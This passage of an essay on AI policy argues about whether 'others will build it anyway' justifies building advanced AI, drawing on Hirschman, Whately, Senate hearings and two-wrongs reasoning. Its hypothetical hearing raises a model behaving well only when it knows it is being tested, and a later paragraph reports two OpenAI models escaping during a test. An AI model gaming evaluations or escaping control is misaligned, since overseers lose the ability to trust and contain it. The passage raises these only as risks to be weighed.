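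*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) finds that "we" shifts without notice between humanity and the firm in two essays by the heads of rival companies. The essays, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, were published within weeks of each other in 2024. When Altman writes that after thousands of years of discovery we have learned to "melt sand" and turn it into chips that can run AI, "we" means all of humanity, so no particular person or company appears to have decided anything. Amodei ends by saying that "we" have the chance to play a small role in making his imagined future real, and a reader could take this to mean his company, his readers or everyone alive.

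Altman also writes of "the path to the Intelligence Age". Barkett remarks that a path implies a destination that existed before anyone set out. The image is common. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, collected 300,000 words of talk about AI from politicians, civil servants, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States, and found four dominant framings, including a journey and a journey that is also a race. Both of these framings leave room to debate how fast to develop AI and who should lead, but they treat turning back as failure.

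Barkett also points out that neither essay argues against slower development or against other institutions leading it. These possibilities "simply do not appear". That is a fair description, though one might answer that an essay on the benefits of AI isn't obliged to ask whether to build it. Two essays are also a small sample, and Barkett has no evidence of how readers took them. His case is weaker for Amodei than for Altman, because the passage he reads as Amodei's outright statement that history has a direction is about democracy and the rule of law, and Amodei hedges it with "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency".

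In Washington, "we" more often means the country. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen using it to mean the United States and the West. It also quotes Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, on what she calls an open secret in the capital: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

### Whether restraint can be both futile and harmful

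The reply combines two objections that people have raised against reforms for centuries. The economist Hirschman (1988) sorted arguments against civil rights, the vote and the welfare state into three kinds in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, an early version of his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). Critics argued that a reform would change nothing important (*futility*), produce the opposite of what the reformers wanted (*perversity*), or endanger something valuable that people already had (*jeopardy*).

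Applied to AI, futility is the claim that restraint changes nothing because others will build anyway. Perversity is the claim that restraint makes things worse, because the others are more reckless. (A warning that restraint would cost the United States its lead is an appeal to jeopardy.)

Hirschman thought it difficult to argue futility and perversity at the same time, and observed that the two objections usually came from different critics. His book gives the example of welfare, according to the blog review *Thoughts on Albert O. Hirschman's The Rhetoric of Reaction (1991)* (2013). Some critics said that benefits encouraged poor people to stay out of work, and others said that the money ended up with the middle class. These objections are hard to combine because money that never reaches the poor can hardly change how they behave.

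The claim that restraint is futile doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to build. The reviewer used to collect signatures for Amnesty International and met people who wouldn't sign because they thought a petition couldn't make any difference. But if signing and not signing are equally pointless, futility is no reason to refuse. Likewise, if a company's restraint would change nothing, the world loses nothing when the company holds back, though the company's shareholders might. Getting from "we can't stop it" to "we should build it" also requires a perversity argument, or some other benefit from building.

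The two objections can both be true if they are about different things. Restraint might not prevent the technology from being built, but it could still change who builds it.

Whether stopping is both futile and perverse depends on how far behind the rival is. Suppose we would finish in five years. If a reckless rival would take six, our stopping delays the technology by a year and puts it in worse hands, so both objections are more or less right. If the rival would take fifteen years, our stopping still leaves the technology to them, but it delays it by ten years, which is far from futile. If several other companies are as fast and as careful as we are, one of them takes our place, so our stopping is futile but not perverse.

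Anybody who makes both objections is committed to saying that the race is close and that the runner-up is worse, and they should be able to support this with evidence. A developer that claims a commanding lead when seeking investment will have trouble opposing a pause on the grounds that rivals are right behind.

Fitting an argument into one of Hirschman's categories doesn't refute it, because some reforms do nothing and some backfire. Hirschman added that these two objections aren't limited to one political side, since people out of power use them against whatever the government is doing. People who worry about AI use them too. In 2016, one of Musk's correspondents warned that OpenAI's openness might increase the danger it was supposed to reduce, which is an argument from perversity.

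### What witnesses told the Senate

Rachel Leach examined how legislators handle the inevitability claim in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. She studied six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted what people said into themes, one of which was that AI is inevitable. She coded the material herself and gives examples instead of counts, so the study is better evidence of what people argued than of how often they argued it. She also writes that ten of sixteen participants came from industry, which doesn't match her own list of 21 witnesses, which has eight in the tech industry and five more partly or formerly in it.

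William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that "The AI genie is already out of the bottle", an image Senator Cory Booker also used. Dally said that algorithms are widely published and anyone can send software around the world at the press of a button. This is a good argument about published algorithms, but it doesn't apply to a model that nobody has trained yet, which would need a great many chips of the kind Nvidia sells.

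Altman told the senators that OpenAI could either give people and institutions time to come to grips with the technology or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. Leach calls this a false dichotomy. The argument is a reasonable defence of releasing early systems gradually, but OpenAI builds the powerful system in both cases.

Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Under such a law, Congress could forbid a company to use a system for some purpose but not to build one.

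Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, concluded that a pause wouldn't happen because AI was in a gold rush, with no rules and very few law enforcers. This is a strange reason for a legislator to give, since he and his colleagues could write the rules. A pause also had support from two of the three witnesses that day, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months.

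By September 2023, Blumenthal had dropped the idea of pausing AI development but still supported regulating it. That month, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing scheme for companies that develop advanced models. Leach goes too far in thinking that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to give up on slowing AI or shaping it in any meaningful way.

Leach also noticed that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also so fragile that strict rules would make it stagnate. The two descriptions can be reconciled in the same way as the futility and perversity arguments, if American rules would stall American companies while others carried on. But then "AI" means AI development worldwide when a witness calls it inevitable, and American AI development when the witness says regulation would stifle it.

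### From "we can't stop" to "we can't have rules"

Once the debate is only about who builds advanced AI first, safety rules can drop out of it too, because anything that slows one side helps the other. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". His examples include a ten-year ban on state AI laws that passed the House of Representatives in May 2025 but was never enacted. Its supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China without it.

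Abiri, a law professor, doesn't dispute that there is a race. He asks whether getting rid of rules would help a country win it safely, and finds that the argument for doing so assumes that the lead gained by dropping rules will last, that the rules seriously slow innovation, and that the extra speed adds more to national security than the missing safeguards take away.

He rejects all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a lead gained by lowering standards wouldn't last long. Clear rules can attract investment, because companies know what is expected of them. And unregulated development would put tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons within enemies' reach and encourage everyone to deploy systems that nobody can control.

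This is a legal scholar's argument rather than a measurement, and its evidence about innovation comes largely from environmental law. The figure for the shrinking gap can also support different conclusions. If capabilities spread in months, being first is worth less, which weakens the case for hurrying. But another company may also soon have what one declines to build, which supports the inevitability claim. People who expect AI to start improving itself will say that a lead of a few months could be enough.

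Abiri's remedy is to build under stronger rules, an option that the race had pushed out of the discussion. He spends little time on whether to build at all.

### Does the framing change minds?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that directly tests the reframing. Such an experiment would tell one group that advanced AI is coming whatever anybody decides, leave that claim out for a second group, and ask both whether anyone should build it.

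The closest evidence is an experiment in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report by GovAI, a research group then at Oxford. All of the American respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a short news article. In one version, a national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. In another, Elon Musk warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. A third gave the same warning and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. All respondents then rated how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China.

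Only the Musk article made much difference, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%. The Hawking article also mentioned war but had little effect, so the warning itself may not have been what changed people's minds. The call to stay ahead of China also had little effect, but the control group had read about an arms race too, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the idea of a race. The experiment is also old, and it concerned military spending rather than a halt.

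Many respondents, even those who had been told about a race, didn't see competing and cooperating as opposites. The correlation between their answers to the statements on investment and cooperation was only −0.05, so a person's view on one barely predicted their view on the other.

When a survey offers the option of halting AI, a fair number of people choose it. In an experiment on political campaigning, *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats in the control group supported banning AI. Support for a complete stop to its development and use was significantly higher among people who had read about campaigns using AI to deceive voters. Supporting a ban in a survey requires no sacrifice, and some of these people might change their minds if they lost access to chatbots, but they evidently considered the question of whether to build AI still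 open.

Mentioning China doesn't rule out restraint for most voters either. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey in which a majority of registered voters, when made to choose, preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant giving up the lead to China. RAND's respondents had overwhelmingly called American leadership important. These results are compatible, since a person can want the US to lead but want safety more. Only the Change Research survey asked people to weigh the two against each other.

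### Proposals not to build

Some people have continued to call publicly for a halt. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the methods behind today's AI. The statement combines two of the six courses of action, agreeing not to build and building later.

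In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason, a libertarian magazine, warned in a November headline that the bill "Would Criminalize Today's AI". That is an objection to the bill's scope, which a legislator could address by changing what the bill covers. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

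A statement and a bill don't show that a halt would work. The bill would bind only people within reach of American law, so Shulman's objection to a pause by one country fully applies to it. A rival might carry on, which is a reason to doubt that the bill would achieve its aim, but Congress can weigh that doubt against the danger, as it does with other bills that might not work.

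## How the burden of proof moves to the objector

Nobody can yet prove that a halt to advanced AI would hold or that a superintelligent system would be safe, so the outcome of a debate can depend on who has the burden of proof. Normally it falls on the person who wants to do the dangerous thing. Changing the question from whether to build advanced AI to who should build it moves the burden to the objector, usually without anyone arguing that it should move.

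### What a presumption is

Richard Whately's *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828) contains the classic account of the burden of proof. Whately, an Oxford clergyman and logician, wrote that a presumption in favour of a view is "such a pre-occupation of the ground" that the view stands until somebody gives a good enough reason against it. He warned that this does not make the view probable. Courts presume that a prisoner is innocent, but if they took this to be a fact, they would have to release him before the trial.

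Whately thought there was a presumption in favour of every existing institution. Change is not good in itself, so whoever wants a change should give a reason for it. But one presumption can cancel another. If you want to abolish a restriction and its defenders tell you to justify the change, you can answer that every restriction is an evil in itself, so they should show that this one prevents something worse.

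The burden of proof can also move from one side to the other over time. When Christianity was new, its preachers had to justify believing in it, but Whately thought that in the England of his own day unbelievers had to justify rejecting it. Similarly, before a machine exists, the people who want it have to make the case for it, but once millions of people depend on it, the burden falls on those who want to get rid of it.

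The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton studied how burdens of proof work in ordinary conversation. In a 1988 article he distinguished a global burden, which participants set at the start for the whole discussion, from local burdens, which pass back and forth as people make claims and question them. Walton also discussed presumptions based on the harm a mistake could do. For example, people who handle guns treat a gun as loaded until they have checked it. This makes sense even if most guns are empty, because checking is easy and a wrong guess can kill someone.

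### A short hearing

Suppose a company asks a county council for permission to build a data centre, where it will train an AI system more capable than any so far. At the hearing, a resident named Ruth asks how the company knows it will be able to control the system. The director answers that earlier models passed all their safety tests. Ruth asks whether a model might behave well in a test only because it recognizes that it is being tested. The director admits that nobody has a reliable way to rule this out.

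If the hearing stopped there, the company should lose, because it had to show that its system was safe enough and it couldn't. But the director then says that a foreign competitor is building the same thing with fewer tests, and asks Ruth what she would have them do. She says that governments should agree to stop. He asks which governments, how they would inspect one another's data centres, and what would happen if one of them cheated. Ruth has read about this and gives partial answers. By now nobody has mentioned the safety tests for twenty minutes. The chair thanks her, remarks that her plan sounds unrealistic, and calls a vote.

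| Before the reply, the developer must show that | After the reply, the objector must show that |
|---|---|
| The system will do what its makers intend | Every country able to build it would agree to a halt |
| Tests would reveal it if the system didn't | Inspectors would catch anyone who cheated |
| People could shut the system down if the tests missed something | The halt would not hand the lead to someone worse |

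The director had to answer for only one machine, which his own company was designing, while Ruth, who has no staff, has to answer for the conduct of governments on the other side of the world. Nobody could complete either list today, so whoever has to complete one loses the argument.

Some of the director's questions are fair. Ruth claimed that governments should agree to stop, so she has a local burden, in Walton's sense, to give some reason to think they could. The director also took on a local burden when he said that a competitor would build the system with fewer tests, but nobody asked him for evidence. At the end, the chair wrongly treats the gaps in Ruth's answers as if they met the company's global burden.

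Ruth also made a tactical mistake. Whately compares people who forget a presumption in their favour to soldiers who leave a fortress they could have held and fight in the open. An innocent man facing a baseless accusation should deny it and ask for proof. If he tries to prove his innocence instead, his evidence will probably fall short, and people may begin to suspect him. Ruth could have said that she didn't know how to stop the competitor, and that the company still hadn't answered her question.

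### Which world is the status quo?

The director might reply that the company never had the burden. No superintelligent system exists, so anyone who wants to build one is proposing a change. But an industry is already trying to build one, and if that is the baseline, the people who want it to stop are proposing the change. Both descriptions of the present are accurate, so who has the burden depends on which one is used as the baseline.

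Part of the answer depends on who is deciding. Whately noticed that the presumption can favour different sides for different people. Anglicans and Presbyterians, for example, each need a reason to leave their own church. For OpenAI in 2026, stopping would be a change. In May 2015 OpenAI didn't exist, so founding it was the change, even if Altman was right that Google would go ahead. The second baseline therefore helps companies that are already building, but not anyone who wants to start.

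Even an established developer's next model is new. Whately points out that the Protestant reformers had to justify everything they changed, but not what they left alone. By the same reasoning, a company could keep selling last year's model without justifying it again, but would have to justify a model with abilities that no earlier model had.

The developer can still appeal to the presumption against restrictions. A ban limits what people may do, so its supporters should show that it prevents a greater harm. This demand is reasonable, but the safety objection is an attempt to meet it. Replying that a competitor would build the system anyway doesn't show that the attempt failed.

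The baseline also doesn't settle how much evidence either side needs. It rests on the idea that change is not good in itself, which is a weak reason for anything when everyone could die. Walton's gun example is a reason to compare how bad each mistake would be instead. If people wrongly wait, they lose some years of better medicine and cheaper goods, but if they wrongly build, they may lose everything. The developer's best answer is that a mistaken halt could be irreversible too, if a reckless rival used the time to gain a permanent lead. Both mistakes would then be terrible, so caution alone wouldn't favour either side, and everyone would have to estimate which mistake is more likely. The developer would need to provide evidence about the rival, just as the objector would need to provide evidence about the halt.

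### The "non-unique" answer

American students who compete in policy debate would call the director's reply an argument that the harm is "non-unique". In policy debate, one team proposes a plan, and the other may argue that the plan has a *disadvantage*, a harm it would cause. The second team has to show that the plan leads to the harm (the *link*), that the harm is serious (the *impact*) and that it won't happen without the plan (*uniqueness*). If the harm is coming either way, the first team answers that the disadvantage is non-unique. For example, if a fire is about to destroy all the trees in a wood, losing them is not a reason to reject a plan to build a road through it.

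In the hearing, the plan is to build the system and the disadvantage is that it might escape control. The director answers that a competitor's system would escape control anyway. If he is right, this is a good answer, because a harm that happens either way isn't a reason to choose one option over the other. But it doesn't refute the link or the impact, so the company's system may still be as dangerous as Ruth fears.

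The harm also has to be equally bad either way. If the fire would have destroyed only half the trees, the road builders have to answer for the rest. Similarly, a company that starts a second dangerous project has to answer for whatever danger it adds.

If the director applies this answer to the harms, he must also apply it to the benefits. If the competitor is going to build the same system, that system will discover the same medicines, so the company can't count them as a reason to build. It can claim only what its own system would do better, most importantly being safer. The director therefore still needs evidence about safety, even though he used this answer to stop discussing it.

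Policy debate also has a convention called *fiat*, which lets teams argue about whether the government should adopt a plan while assuming that it would pass. Otherwise, any round could end with someone pointing out that Congress would never do it. A real council has no such convention and has to consider what others will do. But "they won't" doesn't contradict Ruth's claim that governments should agree to stop.

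### What a critic owes

It can still be reasonable to ask Ruth for a plan. People always end up doing something, so finding a fault in one option settles little until they have looked at the others. Whately partly agreed. He thought an argument against an existing institution should show both that the institution is inconvenient and that a change for the better is possible. He also quoted Samuel Johnson's remark that there are objections to a plenum (a universe with no empty space) and objections to a vacuum, "but one of them must be true". An option can face an unanswerable objection and still be the best one, if the objections to every other option are worse.

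Under this defence, the developer also has a lot to prove. The director would have to compare building now with every alternative, including building later or building something narrower, and the reframing tends to remove those alternatives from the discussion. In practice, people often compare building now only with a halt by one country that a reckless rival exploits. Whately described the same trick in a defender of absolute monarchy who answers criticism with a vivid account of mob rule in Athens and Rome, as if those were the only two ways to run a country.

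A critic of AI has to offer some alternative and a reason to think it better, but doesn't have to prove that it would work perfectly. Similarly, an engineer who finds that a new bridge is going to collapse doesn't have to design another one, because the council can keep the bridge closed. But if people will then cross the river in an overloaded ferry, the council has to take that into account.

Whately also thought that people overrate refutations. A refuted argument should count for nothing, but its conclusion may still be true. If Ruth's treaty wouldn't work, the council has one fewer reason to refuse permission, but it has learned nothing about whether the system is safe.

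### Two standards of evidence

Grace argued in 2022 that people who feared AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it down before examining it. She imagines a group that tries to protect the world by designing a godlike, perfectly good AI and gives up after fifteen years. When somebody suggests stopping the dangerous projects instead, the group refuses to consider it because it would mean coordinating many people. Grace's first guess is that slowing down is "probably" right, and her strongest request is that people be as ambitious about the political problem as they are about the technical one.

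People also hold predictions about advanced AI to unequal standards. They often accept that it will be built on the strength of a general argument, that the technology is valuable and so somebody will make it, but they expect anyone who says it can be stopped to supply a treaty, an inspection scheme and an answer to every way of cheating. Both are predictions about what companies and governments will do, so the prediction that it will be built also needs specific evidence about who will build it and when.

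There is one good reason to treat the prediction that someone will build advanced AI differently from the prediction that a halt can hold. The first comes true if a single builder goes ahead, whereas a halt requires everyone able to build to hold back. This difference counts mainly against a permanent halt, though, and people making either prediction still need to give evidence.

Grace gives examples in which demand was not enough. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Genetically modifying humans might make a country more competitive, but hardly any country pursues it, and countries didn't need an explicit agreement to hold back. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology and that economic forces are weaker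 than most of us think. The comparison with penicillin is limited, because investors are already spending heavily on AI. Her examples still show that a technology's value doesn't make its development inevitable.

She also suspects that people round small effects down to nothing, treating a temporary delay as no delay and a regulation that won't stop every dangerous project as worthless. But she points out that a one-year delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, which could be worth a lot even if people used only a tiny part of that time well.

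Bengio makes the strongest demand for evidence from those who dismiss AI risk. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he writes that the stakes call for very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about, and he finds that most of the reassuring arguments he hears fall far short of that. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. The survey measures opinion, and Bengio agrees that it shouldn't drive policy by itself. But a developer who says the risk is negligible has to explain why so many people in the field disagree.

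Bengio accepts that researchers may already have found most of the scientific principles needed for AGI, but he denies that this means we should leave the rest to competition between companies and countries. A rule would be worth having even if it only lowered the probability of a catastrophe.

His answer on verification is better than Ruth's. A treaty needs a common interest and a way to check compliance, and checking is hard with AI because software is easy to hide. He therefore suggests that manufacturers could make advanced chips that nobody could conceal and that would run only code approved by an authority the parties had chosen together. He admits that the scheme could fail if somebody found a way to train powerful systems with far less computing power, and he recommends using several protections at once. This partly meets the objector's second burden, but governments would first have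 to want a treaty.

He also takes seriously the fear of handing the lead to someone worse. He prefers democracies to autocracies and calls the competition with China a "tragic dilemma". But he worries that people will give more weight to a rival's supremacy than to losing control of AI, because centuries of war have made the first danger familiar while the second still seems speculative. If so, they would be accepting weaker evidence for the danger they find easier to imagine.

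By 2026 some of the people building AI were asking for part of what the objector is expected to supply. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. Grace had guessed in 2022 that convincing the ten most relevant heads of laboratories would produce a decent slowdown. The statement is a reason to doubt that conviction is enough, since its signatories only asked for the means to slow down. But if people with the money and expertise of a frontier developer say that these tools still need developing, they cannot reasonably expect Ruth to supply them.

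### Fixing the burden by law

A legislature can decide who bears the burden of proof, however the debate goes. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new medicine has to show the Food and Drug Administration that it is safe and that it works. Arguing that a competitor would sell something worse does not help the company, partly because the competitor has to pass the same test.

Who bears the burden of proof depends largely on what happens if the regulator does nothing. Until 1962, a company could start selling a new drug in the United States sixty days after it applied, unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the sixty days each time. After thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects, Congress changed the law so that a new drug stays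 off the market until the FDA approves it.

Placing the burden of proof on the developer can also do harm. Grace notes that the FDA banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Regulators have to weigh such losses too. In drug approval, it is settled that the developer bears the burden, but this does not always give the right result.

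The closest current proposal for AI is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Three months earlier, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress failed when it let social media companies regulate themselves. He favoured independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law so that the requirement would apply to all of them. Such a law would answer the inevitability claim for American competitors, because they would face the same rule.

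Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. They think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. A model would stay unreleased if nobody could tell whether it was safe enough, so doubt would count against the developer. The FRONTIER Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three had become law by early December.

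Small details can undo such a rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. The evaluators couldn't block a release, and if they missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. An understaffed agency would let models through because it ran out of time. The framework is weaker than the drug law before 1962, which at least let the FDA object.

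A law can also put the burden on the government. In October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model than it already was. If this critic's reading is right, officials would have more to prove under the bill than without it.

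Approval before release also comes after the company has built the system. A rule about release would not have prevented the escape of OpenAI's two models in July 2026, which happened during a test. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models earlier, before companies used them internally. But a model still has to exist before anyone can test it, so people who think nobody should build superintelligence would need a rule that applies before training.

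No American law binds a foreign rival, either. This matters less for medicines, because a bad drug sold abroad mostly harms people abroad. A rogue superintelligence, as Bengio notes, wouldn't be stopped by borders. Opponents of the MONITOR Act can therefore still argue that it would let China get ahead. But they would have to persuade Congress that China is close enough and careless enough to justify releasing models that nobody has shown to be safe.

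## Whether another's wrong can justify one's own

A company that builds a dangerous AI system because a careless rival is building one may say that the rival left it no choice. Most people think it permissible to injure someone in self-defence, so the usual objection, that two wrongs don't make a right, is false as a general rule. But the conditions for such exceptions are strict, and the argument for building AI does not easily meet them.

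### The textbook fallacy

*Two-wrongs reasoning* means pointing to another wrong to defend an act that would normally be wrong. Logic textbooks of the 1970s treated it as a fallacy. Howard Kahane described the mistake as thinking that if the other side does something, we may do it too. Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair called it an attempt to do the impossible, "to prove that a wrong act is not wrong". They thought that somebody else's wrong could not even reduce the blame for one's own.

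One of Kahane's examples is Senator Robert Dole's defence of President Nixon. Critics alleged that the company ITT had received favours in an antitrust case in return for a large donation to Nixon's 1972 campaign. Dole responded by calling a news conference about improper business money on the Democratic side, but his allegations, if all true, would have meant only that both parties were guilty.

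The philosopher Leo Groarke, in *When Two Wrongs Make A Right*, agrees about Dole but thinks the textbook definition covers too much. People who injure an attacker also do something normally wrong and defend it by pointing to the attacker's wrong. So do people who break the law in protest. Gandhi argued that the British were wrong to stay in India, and that this justified civil disobedience on a huge scale. Groarke also thinks that provocation can reduce blame. A boy who throws stones at classmates after they have tormented him for months is less to blame than a boy who does it out of malice. (Kahane himself allowed exceptions elsewhere, such as killing enemy soldiers in a justified war, according to Wertz (2000), in *The Origin of the Justification of the Two Wrongs Argument*.)

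Groarke finds that the acceptable cases meet two conditions. The act responds to the other wrong and tries to undo or reduce its unjust effects, and no morally better response would work as well. Dole's defence fails the first condition because taking money from ITT did nothing to repair whatever the Democrats had done. Another argument fails only the second. When militants occupied a 14-acre park in Kenora, Ontario, a supporter said that 14 acres was nothing next to the continents that native people had lost. Groarke accepts that the occupiers were responding to a perceived injustice, but the supporter had not shown that milder methods would fail.

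### The scheme applied to AI

In *The Two Wrong Reasoning and the Covid Pandemic*, Groarke and Tindale (2022) set out the reasoning as a scheme with three premises. They use the scheme to assess lockdowns, mask rules and vaccine mandates, and also apply it to self-defence. They don't discuss AI, but the scheme fits the argument for building it.

| Premise | Self-defence | "We must build it because others will" |
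|---|---|---|
| The act responds to another wrong and aims to prevent it | The victim strikes to stop a murder | We build to stop the rival's dangerous project |
| The act is the lesser wrong | Striking the attacker is less wrong than murder | Our building is less wrong than the rival's |
| No response is morally preferable | The victim has no better way to stay alive | Every other way of dealing with the rival is worse |

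Groarke and Tindale think that most cases depend on the second and third premises. With AI, the first is already in doubt.

According to the inevitability claim, the rival will build advanced AI no matter what the developer does, so the developer can't prevent that by building it too. In self-defense, by contrast, a victim who hits an attacker expects the blow to stop the attack. Taken literally, the inevitability claim therefore contradicts the first premise.

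The developer can fall back on Groarke's looser condition, which only requires reducing the effects of the other wrong. Perhaps the rival will still build its system, but won't be first or won't be unopposed. Whether this helps depends on the danger. If the rival might use an obedient AI to dominate everyone else, a competing system could hold it in check. If the rival might lose control of its AI, a competing system helps only if it can contain the rival's AI, and the competing system might escape as well. A developer that finished first could also use its lead to shut the rival down, but this might be an act of war and would need its own justification.

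The scheme's first premise concerns only what an act aims to do, so a sincere but useless response would satisfy it. But that response would fail the third premise, because if our building AI does nothing to stop or soften what the rival does, it is like the second explosives depot, and not building is better.

**Is it the lesser wrong?** A careful developer will say that its system is safer than the rival's. Measuring this is a separate problem, but even if the developer is right, the justification covers only the system it is building. Groarke and Tindale think there was a strong case for lockdowns in Canadian care homes early in the pandemic, since more than 80% of the first wave's deaths happened there and there was no vaccine. They find school lockdowns much harder to justify, because the virus posed very little risk to young children. Similarly, a rival's AI for breaking into computers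 may be a reason to build AI that repairs security flaws, but it is hardly a reason to build a superintelligence that acts on its own.

The conclusion is also provisional. Groarke and Tindale stress that people have to reconsider two-wrongs arguments as they learn more. In Altman's 2015 email, the builder to beat was Google. Even if that was a good reason to found OpenAI, it doesn't by itself justify what OpenAI builds in 2026. The company would need to show that a worse builder still exists and that its own work still holds that builder back.

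**Is there a better response?** Some alternatives would clearly be less dangerous than a second superintelligence project, if they worked. Governments could sign a treaty or limit the supply of chips. A company could offer *conditional restraint*, a commitment to stop or slow down if named others verifiably do the same. To reject these options, the developer needs a reason to think they would fail. The inevitability claim provides one, because trying to stop the system from being built is futile if somebody will build it whatever anyone does.

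The justification is therefore only as strong as the inevitability claim. Good evidence that the rival would accept a verified halt would defeat the justification, even if the developer's system were much safer than the rival's. Even if the inevitability claim were true, the developer could still delay or build a narrower system, and would need further arguments against those options.

An alternative doesn't have to be cheap or convenient to count. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled on a dispute over Danube dams that Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build in a 1977 treaty. Hungary stopped work in 1989, fearing for the environment and for Budapest's drinking water. It pleaded a *state of necessity*, which excuses a state from an obligation if breaking it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril".

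The court rejected the plea. It found that Hungary could have protected the water supply by regularly putting gravel into the river or by purifying the water. Purification would clearly have cost more, but the court did not regard this as decisive. It also noted that negotiations were under way that might have changed the project. Hungary wanted to stop building, whereas AI developers want to continue, but the same reasoning applies. A treaty would be slow and expensive, but that doesn't make building the only option. The court added that a state is not the sole judge of whether it meets the conditions, whereas frontier developers have mostly had to satisfy only themselves.

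### A wrong that has not happened yet

In ordinary self-defence, the attack has started or is about to start. Most American states require both that the attack is *imminent* and that force is *necessary* to stop it (Allhoff 2019, *Self-Defense Without Imminence*). A famous test in international law is just as strict. It comes from an incident in 1837, when a force from Canada crossed the border and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat carrying supplies to rebels. Under the test, the need to act first must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

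Building AI because a rival may finish a dangerous system in several years clearly fails this test. But the test may be too strict for dangers that take years to prepare for. Allhoff argues that if force is the only way to stop an attack, the attack shouldn't have to be imminent. He cites the commentary on the Model Penal Code, which some states have followed. It would let you disable an attacker who is going to fetch reinforcements, rather than wait until you are outnumbered. A developer might say it is in the same position, because by the time the rival's system is nearly ready, it will be too late to start.

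Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, argues that a first strike should be judged by how certain the enemy's attack is, not by how soon it will come. He imagines a state that can defend itself only by striking now. He thinks striking first would be wrong if there is a 5% chance that a neighbour will attack in three days, but reasonable if there is a 95% chance that it will attack in ten years. The International Court of Justice also allowed that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was "certain and inevitable".

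This helps a developer that plans far ahead, but only if it is nearly certain of what the rival will do. Vergara doesn't say how certain one has to be, but he rejects force against unlikely threats. He compares it to using force on someone who is trying to buy a knife, since most people who buy knives don't attack anyone. Although most of the invented probabilities used earlier were fairly high, together they gave only a 28% chance that a particular rival would build a dangerous system within fifteen years. That is much closer to the knife case than to near certainty.

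The military term for acting on such a belief is *preventive war*. The US Department of Defense defines it as a war begun in the belief that conflict, "while not imminent, is inevitable", and that delay would be riskier. Most scholars now consider such wars illegitimate. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* distinguishes preventive self-defence, which responds to a threat that might emerge at some unknown time and place, from pre-emptive self-defence, which responds to a specific course of action that will soon become an attack. "China will get there eventually" describes a threat of the preventive kind. Evidence about a particular Chinese training run would bring the argument closer to pre-emption.

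However, a first strike is almost sure to kill people, while a new AI system may never hurt anyone, so a developer could reasonably ask for a lower standard of certainty. How much lower depends on how dangerous the system is, and the people raising the safety objection think it might kill everyone.

### Danger to bystanders

The harm in self-defence falls mainly on the attacker, who has done something to make it permissible. McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, considers a victim who can either break the attacker's arm or do something less harmful overall that would injure an innocent bystander as a side effect. He thinks the victim should break the attacker's arm. So causing less harm isn't always enough to justify an act, because it also matters who gets hurt.

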